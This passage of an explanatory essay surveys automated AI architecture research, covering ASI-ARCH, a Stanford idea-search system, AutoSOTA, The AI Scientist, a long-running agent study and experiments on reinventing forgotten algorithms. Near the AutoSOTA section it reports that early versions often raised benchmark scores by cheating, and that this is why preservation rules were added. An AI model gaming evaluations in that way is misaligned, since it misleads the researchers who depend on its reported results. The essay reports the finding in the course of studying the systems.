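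Averages like these are also noisy. Gated DeltaNet scored below the design it was meant to improve, mostly because it did badly on one test of yes-or-no questions. Perplexity is a steadier measure, and all five new designs beat the three older ones on it, although HierGateNet did so by only 0.01.

Despite the improvement, the new designs trained 18 to 32 per cent more slowly than DeltaNet, processed input text little more than half as fast and needed at least 40 per cent more memory. Since every model trained on the same amount of text, the slower ones used more processor time in training. The main comparison includes no standard transformer, so it doesn't show how close the new designs come to matching one.

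The number of successful designs rose almost linearly with the number of experiments, and the team concluded that more computing would reliably bring more discoveries. But a count of designs that clear a fixed bar rises linearly whenever the success rate is constant, even if the best design never improves. The average loss and benchmark scores of the top 50 were still improving after 900 experiments, which partly addresses this objection.

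### Where ASI-ARCH's ideas came from

The five finalists keep DeltaNet's memory and add other paths beside it, with gates that control how much each path contributes. FusionGatedFIRNet makes the gates independent by using a separate sigmoid for each. If two paths each have a score of 2, a softmax gives each a weight of 0.5, while separate sigmoids give each 0.88. A path for nearby words and a path for the whole text can therefore be fully active together. The design also adjusts how long its memory lasts, much as an LSTM's forget gate does.

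To trace the ideas, the team had a language model sort the components of every design by origin:

| Origin | All designs (%) | The 105 best (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | 51.7 | 48.6 |
| The system's own experiments | 38.2 | 44.8 |
| Original ideas | 10.1 | 6.6 |

The sorting is rough, since a language model may not recognise an old idea in a new form. Still, original ideas were rarer among the best designs than among the rest. The best designs also relied on gates and convolutions, while more exotic components, such as those inspired by physics, seldom succeeded. Xu and colleagues regard this as sensible behaviour in a specialised field. One would also expect it when every idea has to work right away in a short training run.

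ASI-ARCH relied on papers written by people, but a language model could summarise them. In a trial of 120 experiments, a knowledge store compiled by GPT-5.5 led to slightly better results than the team's own. ASI-ARCH's specialised set-up made a larger difference. With the same language model and number of attempts, 37 per cent of ASI-ARCH's attempts produced an acceptable design, compared with 8 per cent for OpenEvolve, a general-purpose system.

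The system condensed the best designs from its search into general rules and applied them to three other efficient models, each with 340 million weights. Average accuracy rose by 2.05 points for GLA, another linear-attention model, by 0.35 for Mamba-2 and by 0.14 for HGRN2, a recurrent model. Of the three, GLA is the most closely related to DeltaNet and started with the lowest score, so the two smaller gains are a better test of how well the rules generalise.

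ASI-ARCH improved on DeltaNet but kept all of DeltaNet's basic assumptions, and the system's safeguards might have stopped it from dropping any. It discards any design whose loss is more than 10 per cent below DeltaNet's, on the grounds that the design has probably leaked the answer. In a search that began with an LSTM, such a rule would have discarded the transformer as a bug unless a person had checked the rejects. Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply that a transformer would reach a loss of about 3.73 with the computation an LSTM needs to reach 4.4, which is 15 per cent lower.

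### Freedom to change anything

The system that Si and colleagues built at Stanford had fewer restrictions, and its models could suggest anything from a new setting to a new architecture. One task was to train a transformer with 124 million weights to a loss of 3.28 on web text as quickly as possible. In each round the system tried 80 ideas, some combining earlier successes and others deliberately different from earlier ideas.

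After ten rounds, the best recipe cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. For this recipe, Claude Opus 4.5 widened the feed-forward layers, added learned shortcuts across four and eight layers, changed the learning rate and averaged the weights from different points in training. Over 90 per cent of its ideas needed new code, not just changes to settings. The best recipe was still a transformer with alternating attention and feed-forward layers.

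People had done much better on the same task, with a record of 2.1 minutes on a public leaderboard by December 2025. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the leaderboard's contestants had been building on one another's work since 2024, and the search aimed for the lowest loss after 25 minutes instead of the shortest time to reach a loss of 3.28. On the other task, training a small model to solve mathematics problems, the best automated recipe reached 69.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 48.0 for the starting recipe and 68.8 for the best student in a Stanford course.

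Si and colleagues also tried training a language model to generate better ideas, using experimental results as the reward. This improved the average idea but not the best one. For the first task, versions of two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas in a batch at the start of training and 119 by the end. Ideas that followed longer reasoning more often failed to run, so the training favoured short reasoning and safe proposals. That would be a poor way to produce a conceptual leap, which needs one exceptional idea, even if many others fail.

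Some of the ideas closely resembled papers published in the previous three months, although the models had no access to a search engine. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, suggested mixing each position with the two or three preceding positions before every attention layer. The model may have rediscovered a 2025 design independently, but it may also have adapted an older idea from its training data. Primer, a transformer found by evolutionary search, had applied a similar short convolution to queries, keys and values in 2021.

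*AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, April 2026) describes a system with a narrower task. Its eight agents take a published AI paper, get its code to run and try to beat its main result. They succeeded on 105 of 125 papers, in about five hours each. By the team's count, 64 of the successes changed the algorithm, with an average improvement of 8.8 per cent, and the other 41 adjusted settings, with an average improvement of 5.7 per cent.

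The changes varied widely in depth. In one project on moral values in language, the system used six steps of different strengths, instead of one, to spread information through a network of words, and the main score rose from 0.458 to 0.497. In another, most of a 13 per cent speed gain came from deleting an incorrect line of code. Some gains were tiny, as small as 0.02 per cent. Because the system tries many changes and keeps whatever raises the paper's reported score, gains of that size could easily be luck.

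AutoSOTA's rules require it to preserve each paper's data, test procedure and core method. Li and colleagues introduced these rules because early versions often raised scores by cheating. The rules also prevent AutoSOTA from abandoning a paper's central assumption, so if it had been given Google's 2016 translation system, it would have had to keep the LSTMs.

In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) went further towards automating the whole research process with The AI Scientist, a system that chooses a question, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Several of the team work at Sakana AI, Jones's company. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a 2025 conference workshop that accepted 70 per cent of submissions. One scored 6.33, above the usual threshold for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as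 planned. People had supplied the workshop's theme and picked the most promising outputs, but had not edited the papers.

The successful paper reported an idea that did not work, which suited a workshop on negative results. It did not replace an existing design, and the team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. Yamada and colleagues say it is unclear how far AI can produce ideas like the great conceptual leaps in science. Their automated reviewer rated papers higher when the system used newer models, so a 2025 result probably understates what the same system could do with current models.

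### An agent that only climbs

The rules the model worked under may explain part of the caution in these results. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed one agent for about ten weeks and roughly a hundred experiments. The agent worked on an image-recognition network in which attention could only relate channels, each of which records one feature across the whole picture. Image transformers normally apply attention between places in the picture.

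The agent changed one thing at a time, keeping each change that raised accuracy and undoing the rest. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object, accuracy rose from 69.67 to 96.59 per cent. The first change, adding a feed-forward layer to each attention block, accounted for four-fifths of this gain. Transformers have had such layers since 2017. The next few dozen experiments brought steadily less, and of experiments 14 to 42, only six helped, by an average of 0.17 points.

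Progress resumed after people gave the agent access to research papers and allowed it to rewrite the code more freely. The share of experiments that changed code instead of settings rose from 5 to 76 per cent, though the model stayed the same. Several rules changed at once, so the renewed progress can't be attributed to the papers alone.

The method worked much worse on ImageNet-1K, a far larger collection with 1,000 kinds of object. Eighteen experiments raised accuracy from 77.65 to 77.91 per cent, and the improved network had a fifth more weights. Results on the small pictures had also misled the agent. Label smoothing, for example, slightly lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 but raised it on a harder collection with 100 kinds of object.

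Towards the end, the agent repeatedly recommended a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family" in its notes, but ran five experiments in a row that were small variations on its latest success. It never went back to an earlier design to try another route. Safdar and Saadeldin blame this mainly on the rule that a change must improve the score immediately, which turns research into hill-climbing. They think the model was also somewhat cautious itself, because after a bold idea failed, it proposed safe changes for several turns even when the rules allowed another bold one. They observed a single run and did not compare it with one under different rules.

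The agent chose a single attention head on its own, against the usual practice, after multiple heads gave worse results in two tests. But people had fixed the basic design, which used attention only between channels, and the agent worked within it throughout.

AutoSOTA has a rule that might help with this problem. After three consecutive adjustments to settings, it must try a structural change, and it then gets up to five more attempts to make that change work before reverting. Such a grace period would have suited the early transformer, which at first only matched an LSTM. Safdar and Saadeldin recommend something similar, along with keeping several competing designs under consideration, but they have not tested either proposal.

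### Models that have already read the answer

None of these experiments can show whether a language model could have invented the transformer in 2017, because current models were trained on the transformer paper, thousands of explanations of it and a great deal of related code. A model that produces self-attention when asked for a translator without recurrence may only be reproducing what it learned. Telling it to ignore everything after 2016 wouldn't solve the problem, since it can't reliably tell which ideas it would have produced without the later text.

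In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model forget an algorithm, then tested whether it could reinvent the algorithm. They used 20 classic computer science algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. They trained the model to stop revealing one of the algorithms by rewarding readable answers that contained no information about it. Then they gave the model a programming problem that needed the algorithm, with a time limit to rule out slower methods. The model could run code, and a second copy of it commented on failed attempts.

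The team tested three models with 4 to 12 billion weights, making 128 attempts with each model on each algorithm. Without hints, the best model rediscovered Dijkstra's method in 88 per cent of attempts, but all three models failed every attempt at 9 of the 20 algorithms, including Strassen's fast method for multiplying matrices. With step-by-step hints, two of the models solved all 20 problems at least once. So the models could still write the code after the forgetting, and had failed without hints mostly because they lacked the idea.

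Some memory of the algorithm probably survived the training, which would make the models look more inventive than they are, but the training may also have damaged related knowledge, which would make them look less inventive. The models clearly relied heavily on memory, since blocking them from writing an algorithm's name, without any retraining, lowered their success rate by 19 to 39 per cent. These were small models, and much larger ones might do better.

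Making a language model forget the transformer would be harder than making it forget Dijkstra's algorithm. Dijkstra's algorithm is one topic among many, but the transformer's parts appear under many names throughout the last nine years of writing on AI, and in most of the code. Researchers would also have to decide how much to tell the model. Zhao and colleagues told their models that a fast algorithm existed and how fast it should be, whereas in early 2017 nobody could tell the Google team that a translator without recurrence would beat the best LSTMs.

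Another approach is to train a model only on old text. In April 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a model with 13 billion weights. According to Willison's (2026) blog post on the release, it learned from 260 billion word fragments of English published before 1931. The team's announcement, *Introducing talkie*, proposes testing such models on later inventions, such as the helicopter that Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the theoretical computer that Turing described in 1936. It cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who has similarly asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

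The same test for the transformer would need a model trained on text up to early June 2017. There is far more digital text from that period than from before 1931, but it is harder to date because people keep editing old web pages. The model would almost certainly be a transformer itself, so the experimenters would have to hide its code and any modern software library from it. Asking for "a translator without recurrence" would give away the most important design decision, so a fairer task would provide the literature, some processors and the goal of a better translation score with less computing. None of the projects described here ran this test.

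### The search for a successor

A design that nobody has found yet can't be in a language model's training data, so a model searching for the transformer's successor can't recall the answer from memory. In June 2026 Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, announced that he was leaving Google to lead OpenAI's architecture research, which includes the search for a successor. Zimubang (2026), a Chinese technology publication, reported this from posts on X by Shazeer and by Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. In 2024 Google had paid about $2.7 billion for a deal that brought Shazeer and some of his colleagues back from his own company.

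Zimubang connects the move with doubts about the transformer's basic structure, and in particular with the Google DeepMind paper *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026). The paper argues that a transformer is good at looking back over a text but has no natural way to keep an internal state and update it as the text goes on. In a long conversation, for instance, it may take "bank" to mean the side of a river and later treat the same bank as a financial one. In a number-guessing game, it may give contradictory hints.

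The fixed number of layers explains part of this. A recurrent network makes more sequential updates on a longer text, but a transformer passes information through the same number of layers whatever the text's length. Models get around this limit by writing out their intermediate reasoning and reading it back, which gives them extra steps but takes a lot of computing. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* cites several attempts to put recurrence back into transformers. The researchers behind these attempts are reconsidering the decision to drop recurrence, which set the 2017 design apart. This is a larger step than any of the automated systems took with the designs they were given.

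Laboratories are also using AI in this work. Zimubang reports that Anthropic hired Karpathy in May 2026 to start a group that uses its model Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. Experiments on small models that need little compute are well suited to automation. Shazeer has described the ideal as having an idea in the morning, coding it the same day and soon seeing a first result. But he has also said that an improvement to a small model may disappear at full size, and that changes that help separately may not help together. At the largest scale, researchers may have only one training run from which to work out which of many changes helped and which did harm.
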